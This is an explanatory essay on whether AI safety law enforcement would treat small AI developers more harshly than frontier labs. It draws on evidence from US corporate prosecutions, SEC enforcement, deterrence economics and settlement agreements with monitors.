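# Will AI Safety Enforcement Fall Hardest on Small Developers and Spare Frontier Labs?

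## What would uneven enforcement look like, and why might it happen?

Governments use AI safety laws to try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. These laws apply mainly to the companies that build AI systems, and mostly require testing, disclosure and reporting. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models (models that can perform many different tasks) to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents. AI companies must also follow much older laws, such as consumer protection law.

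A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at or near the highest level of capability. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of such firms in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of their systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A small developer builds or adapts AI models or products but has far less revenue and far fewer staff than a frontier developer.

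The effect of the rules depends on how they are enforced. An enforcement action is any formal step a public authority takes against a named company, from a demand for information to a lawsuit, a fine or a ban. Research on corporate crime gives some reason to expect that authorities take these steps more readily against small firms. In *Too Big to Jail*, the law professor Brandon Garrett describes federal prosecutors as badly outmatched by giant companies, which negotiate to avoid the consequences of a conviction. If AI law followed the same pattern, authorities would act more readily against the companies least likely to cause a catastrophe than against those most likely to.

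A few legal terms recur in this debate. In a settlement, a company accepts terms, usually a payment and some promises, and the authority ends the case. A civil penalty is a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but drop them later if the company meets set terms; under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges. Either kind of agreement may require a monitor, an outsider who checks that the company carries out promised reforms. Garrett, quoted in The New York Review of Books, says the purpose of these agreements is to "rehabilitate a company" by having it build systems that detect and prevent crime.

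### Four meanings of "falls hardest"

Suppose that a ten-person company with $2 million in annual revenue and a frontier developer with $20 billion both fail to report a serious incident. The law could treat the small company worse in at least four ways.

Small developers could face more enforcement actions per violation than frontier labs do. Most people seem to mean this when they say that enforcers pick on the weak.

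Or both companies could face an action and pay the same $1 million, which would be half a year's revenue for the small company and less than half an hour's for the frontier developer. The sanction would be uneven relative to the size of each firm, even if the enforcer treated both identically.

The sanctions could also differ in kind. The small company might get a conviction or a ban, while the large one gets a deferred prosecution agreement and a monitor. The large company may well pay more, but it keeps its licences and government contracts.

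Finally, the small company could suffer even without any enforcement action. If compliance requires a $500,000 audit, that would take a quarter of the small company's revenue but a negligible share of the large lab's. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) lists such "compliance moats" among the ways AI regulation could fail: only large labs can afford to comply, so heavy costs entrench the incumbents.

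Evidence for one of these is often not evidence for the others, and they can point in opposite directions. "Billion-dollar fines have become the new normal," Garrett said in the University of Virginia's *Law Professor’s Book Takes Government to Task for Going Easy on Corporations*, though he added that they come from a few blockbuster cases each year. A billion-dollar fine is the heaviest sanction in dollars but can still be light relative to the company's size and lenient in form.

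Uneven enforcement also depends on how a law is drafted. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that would apply only to companies spending above a high threshold on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Such rules would not cover small developers, who would therefore have no compliance costs and face no enforcement under them. The prediction would then have to be that authorities don't use the new law against the largest companies but continue to apply older laws to everyone else.

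### Why counting cases proves little

Comparing the number of actions against small and large companies doesn't show which group enforcement falls on hardest, because there are far more small companies. Suppose a country has 1,000 small developers and five frontier developers, and its regulator brings twenty actions against small developers and one against a frontier developer. Small developers face most of the actions, but only one in fifty of them faces one, compared with one in five frontier developers.

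Neither comparison gives actions per violation. If the small companies committed 40 violations between them and the frontier developers 50, the regulator acted on half of the small companies' violations and 2% of the frontier developers'. If the small companies committed 2,000 and the frontier developers two, the rates are 1% and 50%. The same twenty-one cases are consistent with both scenarios, and nobody outside the companies knows which is true. Garrett similarly acknowledges, according to a *Book Review* of *Too Big to Jail*, that the extent of corporate crime is unknowable, since prosecutors never learn of some of it and ignore some of the rest.

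The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, is perhaps the best-documented example of how far official counts differ from actual misconduct. Its annual release, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), reports 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals, 1,095 investigations closed without action, and 456 enforcement actions. Tips are an unreliable measure of violations because not every tip involves one and many violations produce no tip.

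Enforcement counts can also change without a matching change in misconduct. The SEC brought 60 actions in the third quarter of its 2026 fiscal year, about 58% below the average for that quarter in the previous eight years, according to Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026). Securities fraud probably did not fall by that much. Brattle attributes the drop to a structural decline in enforcement, perhaps with more selectivity about which cases to bring.

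Enforcement totals also depend on what an agency counts as a case. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, Velikonja (2016) went through fifteen years of SEC actions by hand. Of the 755 actions that the agency announced as a record for fiscal 2014, almost half were either follow-on proceedings (254), typically second or third cases against people it had already pursued for the same conduct, or cases against companies that had failed to file their reports (112). After she corrected for cases like these, enforcement had stayed roughly level since 2002.

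Economists can partly work around the missing denominator by comparing firms that are alike except in, say, their political connections. The country has only five to ten frontier developers, too few for that method to work for AI. The evidence will have to come from individual cases that show what an authority knew about a company and what it then did.

### The expected penalty

The standard way to think about whether a sanction deters comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more by doing so than from the alternatives, and he set aside theories about criminal character. He meant this to cover white-collar offences and tax evasion as much as robbery.

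The central quantity is the expected penalty: the probability that an offender is caught and sanctioned, multiplied by the size of the sanction. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the simplest case, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which makes an expected penalty of $100. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, write the offender's decision as a single inequality. With *g* for the gain from the violation, *p* for the probability of a sanction and *f* for the fine, the offender goes ahead if and only if

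*g* > *pf*.

To deter a company that cares only about average outcomes, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the company's gain from the offence (Becker's condition). If the aim is to make offenders bear the harm *h* that they cause, the fine should be *h*/*p*, where *p* is the probability that they have to pay it. For example, if an offence does $1 million of damage and is punished one time in ten, the fine should be $10 million.

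For safety purposes, enforcement should count as uneven if it deters only small developers, even when the law is applied consistently. Suppose a statute caps fines at $1 million and the enforcer catches half of all violators, large or small. The expected penalty for skipping a safety test is then at most $500,000. That is enough to deter a small developer that would save $200,000 by skipping the test, but not a frontier developer that would gain $50 million by skipping it and releasing its model a month early. Deterring the frontier developer at the same rate of detection would take a fine of at least $100 million.

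The model simplifies by treating a company as a single rational decision-maker that knows its odds of being punished. It also treats the probability and severity of punishment as interchangeable, although Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability has more effect than changing the severity. If that is right, rare giant fines deter less than the model predicts. The theory also does not recommend punishing every violation, because catching offenders costs money. Polinsky and Shavell show that, once that cost is counted, the best achievable policy leaves some underdeterrence. One unpunished violation by a large company therefore does not prove that enforcement is failing, but persistently leaving the most harmful violations unpunished would be a failure.

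### How an enforcer picks its cases

Enforcers have fixed budgets, which can be enough to make them favor either small or large targets. An enforcer with $10 million to spend in a year, for example, could bring many small cases or spend the whole budget on one large case.

| | Small cases | One large case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per case | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Cases the budget allows | 20 | 1 |
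| Chance of winning each | 90% | 50% |
| Money from each win | $0.2 million | $500 million |
| Expected wins | 18 | 0.5 |
| Expected money | $3.6 million | $250 million |

The small cases would bring the enforcer 18 wins and $3.6 million, while the large case would bring an average of half a win and $250 million. Which it chooses depends on whether the legislature judges it by wins or by money. The large case stays ahead on money unless its chance of success drops below 0.75%. But an enforcer that takes it has a 50% chance of ending the year with nothing to show the legislature. And if the defendant doubles the cost of the litigation to $20 million, the enforcer cannot afford the case, however good the odds.

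Stigler thought real agencies measured their success by counting wins. He observed that they in effect use their annual reports to justify past spending and ask for more. His example was the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. It reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles, but gave no criterion for whether that was too much or too little. Such an agency will look for "numerous, easy cases to dress up its record". Stigler thought a sensible agency would go after frequent violators and those who do the most damage.

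The SEC's history supports him fairly well. Cases against companies that had failed to file reports, which the agency usually wins by default, rose from 10 in 2005 to more than 100 a year, and accounted for 35% of all defendants in 2013, according to Velikonja's figures in The Intercept (2015). She also found that the agency filed 36 actions over late reports of insiders' share dealings in September 2014, the last month of its fiscal year. She says she can't tell from her data how the SEC chooses its targets, only that the statistics it reports to Congress probably influence the choice. The SEC's present leadership is blunter, complaining in its release for fiscal 2025 that earlier commissions misapplied resources to "run up numbers".

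That same year's results look very different depending on the measure. The law firm Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) reports that actions fell by 22% while the monetary total hit a record $17.9 billion, of which $14.9 billion came from a single judgment over the Stanford Ponzi scheme. The SEC's own figure is $2.7 billion, which excludes that scheme and sums that defendants had already satisfied in other courts.

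In Richard Posner's model of enforcement, set out in *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies* (1974), an agency may not pursue the large cases even if it wants only to maximise the public benefit of its victories. Its chance of winning a case depends on its share of what the two sides spend on it, adjusted for how effective its spending is. The agency's budget is fixed, but the defendant keeps hiring lawyers as long as they save it more than they cost.

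In Posner's numerical example, an agency has $50 to spend on twenty small cases, each worth $10 to the public, and five large ones, each worth $40. Each group is therefore worth $200 in total. The agency does best by spending $1.66 on each small case and $3.36 on each large one, so two-thirds of its budget goes to the small cases. The small defendants spend $2.14 each in response, and the large ones spend $8.44. The agency expects to win 87% of the small cases and 43% of the large ones. Moving money to the large cases would lower the total benefit, so Posner argues that a docket full of minor cases does not show that the agency is stupid or timid.

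The result depends on the stakes. In Posner's model, the agency spends more on a type of case as the public benefit from winning it rises, and less as the defendant has more to lose. His large cases are worth only four times as much as his small ones. A case over a violation that risked a catastrophe would be worth vastly more, so under the same model the agency would spend most of its budget on it, unless the developer's stake in winning had grown just as much. That might be true of a company whose whole business depends on its next AI model.

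### What favours the large company

Most people would attribute uneven enforcement to the gap in legal spending, and Posner's arithmetic shows that this gap can make even an honest agency's enforcement uneven. Garrett describes large corporations willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on lawyers to fight charges, and concludes that agreements without a conviction may be the only way to achieve justice against them. Stigler adds that regulated businesses can also fight outside the courtroom, by lobbying to limit the agency's appropriations and by loading it with costly work that forces it to drop other things. A frontier developer also has a reason to contest small matters, because it will deal with the same regulator for years and so cares whether a case sets a precedent. Posner notes that most defendants don't care about precedent because they never expect to meet the agency again.

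Control of the evidence may matter more in AI than in most industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the public currently relies on large developers to find out what the most advanced systems can do and what risks they pose, and they expect this to continue even under robust regulation. An authority that relies on developers in this way learns of many violations only if the violator reports them. If legal duties began only when a model showed some dangerous property, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Smaller companies have secrets too, but a small company selling a faulty chatbot or a fraudulent "AI" product tends to leave the evidence with its customers. Enforcers do have one advantage with large companies, which is that they have many employees, any of whom may talk. The SEC paid about $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025.

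Prosecutors fear the collateral consequences of a conviction, meaning the harm it does beyond the sentence itself, such as lost licences, lost government contracts or layoffs among people who did nothing wrong. The larger the company, the more bystanders a conviction hurts, and the stronger the case for a settlement. This fear is likely to affect the form of the sanction much more than the chance of facing one.

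Governments may also hesitate to act against a firm they rely on. Heese (2019), in *The Political Influence of Voters’ Interests on SEC Enforcement*, found that large employers are less likely to face SEC enforcement. This holds among firms of similar size, so it seems to reflect jobs and the voters who hold them. An earlier version of the paper, cited by Velikonja, reports that the effect is stronger in presidential election years for companies headquartered in politically important states. Frontier developers employ few people relative to their wealth, so any protection they get would probably come from something else, such as a government's own use of their models or its wish to stay ahead of a rival country.

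Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is the most familiar mechanism and the hardest to establish. Mehta describes how concentrated industries usually gain this influence, by lobbying, hiring former regulators and shaping the wording of rules. Correia (2014), in *Political connections and SEC enforcement*, found that firms with long-standing political connections, built through contributions and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC actions and paid lower penalties when they did. According to Velikonja's summary of the study, donors to members of the SEC's oversight committees faced enforcement about half as often as other firms. These are correlations, and connected firms may behave better or get better legal advice. Audit Analytics' *Is the SEC Captured*, however, describes a study of comment letters (letters in which SEC staff question a company's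 filings) that contradicted the assumption that connected firms receive less scrutiny. The findings are compatible, since a letter takes far fewer agency resources than a lawsuit.

### What cuts the other way

Large companies attract attention, which creates pressure to act. Woll (2021), in *Corporate Prosecutions*, finds that the Justice Department was under heavy pressure to hold large financial institutions to account after the 2008 financial crisis, and that prosecutors did not look away. This complicates the common view that the big banks were "too big to jail". The 2022 version of *Corporate Prosecutions* describes large companies as increasingly on trial, with many of the world's biggest firms paying fines well above a billion dollars over the preceding decade. A frontier developer with hundreds of millions of users can expect the same treatment if something goes visibly wrong, but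 publicity creates no pressure to act on a violation that stays inside the company.

Deep pockets attract enforcers as well, at least those whose legislatures judge them by money, as the invented enforcer's choice showed.

Greater harm should also draw enforcement toward larger developers. Stigler expected the state to pursue larger offences more tenaciously, which raises the probability of a sanction along with its size. He also noted that repeated violations make being caught at least once more likely. If each violation carries a chance *p* of detection, the chance of being caught at least once in *n* violations is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 5% chance of detection per violation, a company that commits twenty violations has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, compared with 5% for a company that commits one. A developer with many products and releases is therefore more likely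 to be caught for something, although it still escapes punishment for nearly all of its violations.

The last of these forces is that a small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages or fines that its conduct could lead to. Suppose a violation does $5 million of harm and leads to a sanction one time in four. The fine would have to be $20 million for the expected penalty to equal the harm. A company with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, so its expected penalty is $250,000, a twentieth of the harm. On this reasoning, fines deter small developers too little, which is the opposite of the usual complaint that enforcement falls too hard on them.

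But in Polinsky and Shavell's model, prison makes sense only once the fine has taken everything the offender has. For a company, the nearest equivalent to prison is a ban or an order to close. An unbiased enforcer might therefore fine the large developer and shut down the small one, because only the large one could pay.

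## Do prosecutors treat large companies more leniently than small ones?

In the United States, small companies that settle federal criminal cases nearly always plead guilty, while large ones avoid a conviction about half the time. The evidence for this gap is good, but leniency is only one of several possible reasons for it. There is much less evidence that small companies are more likely to face a case at all.

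### Who gets convicted

The fullest record of convicted companies comes from the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines that federal judges use to set punishments. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022) reviews its data on the 4,946 organisations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal 1992 and fiscal 2021. Of these, 70.4% had fewer than 50 employees and 6.4% had 1,000 or more. Only 4.8% were publicly traded. In fiscal 2025, according to the Commission's *Organizations Section*, courts sentenced 110 organisations, of which 65.7% had fewer than 50 employees. The share with 1,000 or more had risen to 19.4%, though that is only 21 companies.

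Nearly all companies are small, so these figures don't show that prosecutors single out small ones. Companies with 1,000 or more employees make up well under 1% of American employers but employ more than a third of private-sector workers, so 6.4% is many times their share of employers and far below their share of workers. The right benchmark depends on whether crime rises with the number of companies or the number of employees, which nobody has measured. The data also leave out companies that received an agreement instead of a conviction, so every agreement with a large company raises the small companies' share.

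Any one large company is much more likely to face prosecutors than any one small company. Matthews (2014), in *The Justice Department is now in your boardroom, in a big way*, cites preliminary research from George Mason University on more than 500 criminal settlements with public companies, suggesting that about one in ten Fortune 100 companies, the largest in the country by revenue, was operating under a deferred or non-prosecution agreement. In fiscal 2025, courts sentenced about 71 companies with fewer than 50 employees, out of several million. The two figures cover different years and different outcomes, but no plausible adjustment would close a gap that wide. Small companies could still face more cases per violation, as the complaint that prosecutors pick on the weak requires, but these data don't show whether they do.

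How often prosecutors charge large companies also depends on who is in office. Garrett (2020), in *Declining Corporate Prosecutions*, compared the last twenty months of the Obama administration with the first twenty months of the first Trump administration. Prosecutions fell from 71 to 17 for financial institutions and from 34 to 13 for public companies, and total penalties fell from $14.15 billion to $3.4 billion. Large companies are very unlikely to have become that much more law-abiding in so short a time, so their chance of being prosecuted for a given violation almost certainly fell.

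### Who gets an agreement instead

Garrett and the law librarian Jon Ashley built the Corporate Prosecution Registry to track federal cases against companies, including those that end without a conviction. In 2017 it held 3,028 settled cases from the previous 25 years. Corporate Crime Reporter's *New Corporate Crime Database Up and Running* breaks them down by type of company.

| | Private companies | Public companies |
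| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled cases | 2,678 | 350 |
| Guilty pleas | 2,394 (89%) | 164 (47%) |
| Deferred or non-prosecution agreements | 284 (11%) | 186 (53%) |

Public companies accounted for 12% of the settlements but 40% of the agreements. This is strong evidence that large and small companies receive different kinds of sanctions. It is not evidence about how often prosecutors open cases or how much companies pay.

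"Public" is only a rough stand-in for "large". The Registry has no way to determine a company's size, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jon Ashley on the Corporate Prosecution Registry*, and some private companies are enormous, as OpenAI was by the end of its first decade. Including such companies in the private group probably lowers that group's plea rate, so the real gap between large and small companies is likely wider than the gap in the table.

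The Registry also misses some cases. Garrett suspects that prosecutors and companies have signed non-prosecution agreements that neither side made public. Ashley has sued twice to obtain agreements that the Justice Department had announced but not released. Any cases still hidden are agreements rather than pleas, so the Registry probably overstates how often companies plead guilty. No one can tell how much of that error comes from missing agreements with large companies.

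Large companies may plead guilty less often because they commit the types of crime that prosecutors settle leniently, but foreign bribery, the largest and best-known example, explains only roughly six points of the 42-point gap. By June 2020, 79% of the Registry's 3,485 cases had ended in guilty pleas, compared with 26% of foreign bribery cases (46 of 174), where most defendants are large multinationals. The 2017 figures include 91 foreign bribery cases against public companies, 26 of which ended in pleas. Excluding all 91 raises the share of public companies' settlements that were guilty pleas from 47% to 53% (138 of 259). Other differences between the crimes might explain more of the gap.

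Garrett says large companies won leniency by telling prosecutors that a guilty plea would damage their reputations and harm them in ways that were hard to predict. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that this reverses the usual logic of criminal justice, in which more serious violations bring stricter consequences. He also thinks the companies' argument has weakened, because several large public companies have since pleaded guilty without collapsing. He attributes this partly to regulators, who joined the negotiations and limited the fallout.

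Prosecutors seem to have moved in the same direction. *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that negotiates these settlements for companies, counts 74 public resolutions in 2025, of which only 14 were deferred or non-prosecution agreements. Guilty pleas made up 248 of the 331 resolutions between 2022 and 2025, and brought in $3.1 billion of the $4.4 billion recovered in 2025. All eight resolutions worth $1 billion or more since 2022 involved a guilty plea. Between 2009 and 2020, by contrast, six deferred or non-prosecution agreements carried criminal penalties of that size.

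This is the best evidence against the claim that the largest companies avoid conviction, and it is a reason for caution about figures from the 2000s and 2010s. But a resolution can "involve" a plea without the parent company pleading guilty. In two of the six earlier agreements, a subsidiary or affiliate pleaded guilty as part of the deal. Gibson Dunn also sorts cases by type of resolution, not company size, so its figures cannot show whether the gap between large and small companies has closed.

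An agreement and a guilty plea can have much the same terms. The usual agreement required a fine, ethics training and a better compliance programme, according to The New York Review of Books, and prosecutors increasingly wrote the same terms into guilty pleas. A company with an agreement benefits mostly by avoiding a conviction, which gives it some protection from the collateral consequences.

### Whether anyone at the company faces charges

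When prosecutors reach an agreement with a company, they usually don't charge its employees. In *Too Big to Jail*, Garrett found that prosecutors charged individuals alongside 89 of 255 agreements. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), also by Garrett, extended the count to 306 agreements from 2001 to 2014, many with Fortune 500 and Global 500 companies. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in 104 of these cases (34%).

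Prosecutors charged 414 people, mostly middle managers. Only 26 were chief executives and 28 were chief financial officers. Of the 308 people who pleaded guilty or lost at trial, 128 (42%) received jail time. The average sentence was 18 months counting those who got no jail time, and 40 months among those who did. About 15% of the cases failed through dismissals, acquittals or reversals on appeal, which is an unusually high rate.

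Charges against individuals later became even rarer. Garrett counted 134 cases with individual charges among 497 agreements from 2001 to 2018, or 27%. Subtracting the earlier count leaves about 30 out of 191 agreements after 2014, or 16%. This later figure is approximate because prosecutors sometimes charge people years after the company settles, and the Registry keeps adding older cases. Even so, Garrett found no noticeable increase in individual charges after the Justice Department announced in 2015 that it would focus on individuals.

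Among convicted organisations, which are mostly small, individuals are charged more often. Grilli and colleagues report that 53.1% of organisations sentenced between fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2021 had at least one individual co-defendant. People who commit crimes through a small company seem more likely to be charged themselves. This is another difference in kind, and it may matter more for deterrence, because shareholders pay a company's fine but executives have to serve their own prison sentences. However, the comparison doesn't adjust for the type of crime, and a small company's owner is much easier to connect to the crime.

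### Similar violations, different sanctions

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, came closer to comparing similar cases in *Is Investor Protection the Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (2009). He studied all actions by the SEC, which brings civil rather than criminal cases, against broker-dealers in 1998, 2005, 2006 and the first four months of 2007. Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for clients and for themselves. Gadinis counted a firm as big if its shares were listed on an exchange. He compared cases with similar harm to investors, which he measured by disgorgement, the illegal profit a defendant has to give up.

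The SEC first chooses whether to act against the firm, its employees or both. In Gadinis's *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (2012), about 40% of the actions involving big firms targeted only the firm, compared with 10% for smaller firms. The SEC then chooses whether to sue in court or bring an administrative proceeding before an agency judge. Court is riskier for the defendant because an injunction is more likely to lead to a ban from the industry. For the same type of violation and similar harm, big firms and their employees were more likely to avoid court.

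Large firms also did better within the administrative proceedings. A quarter of the small-firm defendants received permanent bans, compared with one in twenty of the large-firm defendants. A difference remained after Gadinis accounted for the violation and the harm.

Gadinis then tested some innocent explanations. He read the cases about failure to supervise subordinates, where he thought big and small firms' conduct was most likely to differ, and found that the facts were almost indistinguishable. The differences in treatment also persisted in cases where both big and small firms were likely to have hired outside counsel, so better lawyers probably don't explain them. A regulator might reasonably spare a big firm to protect the financial system, but that argument doesn't apply to the firm's employees, who also got lighter treatment.

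He is more tentative about the motive. Big firms headquartered in favourable locations received lower sanctions than big firms elsewhere, which could mean that SEC officials were thinking about their next jobs. This evidence is weak because firms in those locations may also differ in other ways.

Gadinis measures harm by disgorgement, which defendants often negotiate as part of a settlement. If big firms bargain it down more than small ones do, cases that appear equally harmful would involve more harm at the big firms, and Gadinis would be understating the favouritism. His data are also old and cover only one industry and one civil regulator. Even so, his study is the best evidence that size itself affects the kind of sanction.

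The study covers only cases the SEC had already brought, so it cannot show whether the agency was more likely to pursue small firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Assessing the SEC’s Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct* (2023) describes evidence that the SEC strengthened its enforcement against large firms after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on corporate accounting. But an agency can pursue large firms more often and still give them lighter penalties. Executives of small broker-dealers have complained for years that FINRA, the industry's main regulator, targets them because they cannot fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). These executives have an obvious interest in saying so, and their complaints don't establish the rate of enforcement per violation.

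A large firm may also escape some of the consequences of losing a case. Certain violations automatically disqualify a firm from parts of the securities business unless the SEC grants a waiver. In Roll Call's *Wall Street Regulator Coddles Big Banks but Clobbers Small Firms* (2018), the law professor J.W. Verret defends waivers, arguing that a whole company and its investors shouldn't suffer for the misconduct of a few people. This argument favours large firms, because at a small firm those few people may be the whole company. It would be more convincing if individuals at large firms were punished in their employer's place, but Gadinis found that they often weren't.

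### Large fines, small shares

Large companies do pay most of the money in fines. Courts fined organisations nearly $33 billion between fiscal 1992 and fiscal 2021. The average fine was over $9 million, but the median was $100,000, so half of the fined organisations, about 1,800, paid that much or less. Together they paid at most $181 million, or 0.6% of the total. In fiscal 2025, six money laundering fines made up 55% of the $2.99 billion that courts imposed.

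The sentencing guidelines are also harsher on large organisations in one respect. When senior staff took part in a crime or tolerated it, the court adds one to five points to the organisation's culpability score, which raises the fine, and larger organisations get more points. The judgment-proof problem also limits what poorer organisations pay, since about a third of sentenced organisations could not pay their fine in full.

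Large fines may simply reflect large crimes, so a fine's severity has to be judged relative to something, such as the size of the crime. *Punishing Corporations*, a review of the economics of corporate sanctions, attributes much of the increase in fines since the 1980s to bigger crimes, not just tougher punishment.

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, Lund and Sarin (2021) compared fines with company size. They took 384 federal prosecutions of public companies between 2001 and 2018 from Garrett's data and matched most of them to financial records. After combining cases about the same misconduct, they had 348 prosecutions involving 272 parent companies. They called a company a recidivist if prosecutors had brought more than one case against it. Penalties here include restitution and forfeited profits as well as fines.

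| | One-time offenders | Recidivists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent companies | 221 | 51 |
| Average penalty | $122 million | $256 million |
| Penalty as a share of assets | 16.84% | 0.22% |
| Penalty as a share of revenue | 19.28% | 0.55% |
| Penalty as a share of market value | 19.67% | 0.42% |

The recidivists were much larger than the other offenders. They paid about twice as much in dollars but only around an eightieth as much relative to their assets. Their fines for later offences were higher in dollars than those for their first, but lower as a share of assets or revenue. This is the clearest support for the idea that sanctions are uneven relative to firm size.

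This comparison is limited because all of these companies are public, so even the smaller ones are very different from a ten-person developer. A few companies whose assets had collapsed by the time they settled can also skew averages like these.

A more basic objection is that a fine does not have to grow with the company. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the right fine depends on the harm and the chance that the company will have to pay for it. The company's assets matter only if they are too small to cover the fine. If one office of a giant company pays a $1 million bribe, the assets of the rest of the company are not obviously relevant. Lund and Sarin answer that harm usually does grow with size. Volkswagen's emissions cheating did so much damage because the company had sold millions of cars. Their answer is convincing for violations built into a product that millions of people use, but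 much less convincing for a crime in one branch office. They also concede that the smaller companies in their data might have committed worse crimes.

Lund and Sarin think low relative fines are more likely to come from limits on the size of fines than from lenient prosecutors. Statutes often cap fines, and fining Volkswagen 16% of its assets would have meant a fine of $81 billion, which may be politically impossible. Prosecutors also have little reason to seek fines that large, because a $1 billion fine makes headlines however rich the defendant is. Wells Fargo's $1 billion settlement was about 0.1% of the bank's assets. If these limits are the main cause, appointing tougher prosecutors would change little.

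Lund and Sarin also take repeat offending as a sign that the fines don't deter. The share of prosecutions involving recidivists rose from 7% in 2010 to 28% in 2011 and reached 50% in 2015. But large companies will offend repeatedly even if their employees are no worse than anyone else's. If one employee in 10,000 commits a crime each year that prosecutors discover, a company with 50,000 employees would average five cases a year, while a company with 1,000 would average one every ten years. The larger company would be a recidivist within months and the smaller one would probably have a clean record for years, even though their employees offend at the same rate. An opinion piece, Bloomberg Government's *SEC Litigation Enforcement Should Give Firms Their Day in Court*, makes a similar point in defence of large firms. Lund and Sarin accept that this could explain part of the pattern, but their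 figures on relative fines don't depend on it.

### Reasons other than leniency

Small companies may plead guilty more often because the owner and the company are nearly the same thing. Under US law, a company is criminally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work. In a ten-person company the offender may well be the owner, so the same evidence convicts both. An owner who committed the crime can't offer to investigate it and hand over the culprit, as a large company can. Fewer people will also think that a large company's shareholders deserve a conviction.

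This probably explains much of the difference in charges against individuals. It explains less well why large companies avoid conviction. The same liability rule covers them, and Garrett told Corporate Crime Reporter that companies almost always admit in these agreements that a crime took place. Once a company has admitted the crime, the prosecutor must be sparing it for some reason other than difficulty of proof, such as collateral consequences, the cost of a trial or the value of its cooperation.

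Large companies might also earn their agreements by reporting themselves. Of the convicted organisations whose fines courts calculated under the guidelines between fiscal 1992 and fiscal 2021, only 1.5% received credit for disclosing the offence before an investigation began. In fiscal 2025, none of the 36 did. This could be because self-reporting keeps companies out of the conviction data or because few companies report themselves, and recent numbers favour the second explanation. Only six of the 74 resolutions in 2025 cited voluntary disclosure, according to Gibson Dunn. Four of those ended with prosecutors declining to bring charges and two with non-prosecution agreements, so voluntary disclosure can account for at most two of that year's 14 agreements.

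Cooperation after an investigation has begun is more common, but it doesn't reliably prevent a conviction. In the thirty-year data, 54.6% of the convicted organisations with calculated fines received credit for fully cooperating and accepting responsibility. A large company may have more to offer, such as a long internal investigation by an outside law firm. If prosecutors grant agreements because of that extra cooperation, they are rewarding something companies can buy.

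Some convicted companies also had little left for a prosecutor to protect. Grilli and colleagues found that 17.6% of sentenced organisations were defunct by the time of sentencing and another 13% were in financial stress. The defunct companies had no employees left for a conviction to harm. But courts identified only 4% of the organisations as operating primarily for a criminal purpose.

Compliance programmes give large companies a more lasting advantage. The Justice Department announced in 1999 that prosecutors would consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, and a good programme may persuade them to defer the case. Of the organisations that courts sentenced over the thirty years, 89.6% had no programme. The policy doesn't explicitly favour large companies, but a company with thousands of employees can afford a compliance department and one with ten usually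 can't. Frontier AI developers already employ lawyers and safety teams, so a similar policy for AI violations would favour them even if prosecutors didn't intend it.

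## Do settlements and outside monitors change how large companies behave?

A settlement that spares a large company a conviction could still be worthwhile for the public if the company behaves better afterwards. This is hard to check because prosecutors decide for themselves whether a company has kept its promises, and the monitors' reports that could show whether they are right are usually secret. The evidence that has become public suggests that a monitor with real access can find problems that managers would prefer to hide, and that the threat of prosecution behind these agreements is weaker than it looks.

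### How an agreement works

A deferred prosecution agreement begins with an investigation. The company usually cooperates and admits the facts of the crime, while its lawyers negotiate the charge, the payment and the promised reforms. Prosecutors then file the charge and the agreement in court and ask the judge to put the case on hold, often for several years. A non-prosecution agreement normally involves no judge because prosecutors file no charge.

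Even in a deferred prosecution, the judge has little say over the terms. US law requires criminal trials to start promptly, so prosecutors need a court's approval to delay one. But appeals courts have kept judges from using that approval to review the agreement itself. *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur, 2017) describes a ruling that a judge cannot supervise how the parties carry out an agreement without some showing of impropriety.

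Most agreements also require changes inside the company. According to Arlen and Kahan (2016), in *Prosecutors in the Boardroom*, the usual changes are a compliance programme with specified features, new reporting lines, extra directors, changes to business practices and a monitor. Alexander and Cohen found compliance terms in 91 of the 157 agreements that public companies or their subsidiaries signed between 1997 and 2011. Their count appears in Arlen and Kahan's *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*.

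The company plays a large part in choosing its monitor. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) sets out the procedure for the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which Galeotti headed at the time. The company nominates three to five candidates and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them and recommend one to a standing committee of officials, which votes. The head of the division then reviews the choice, and the Deputy Attorney General's office makes the final decision. If prosecutors find the candidates unqualified, they ask the company for others. A candidate must have no financial interest in the company and must not have worked for it in the previous two years. The company must promise not to hire the monitor for at least two years afterwards.

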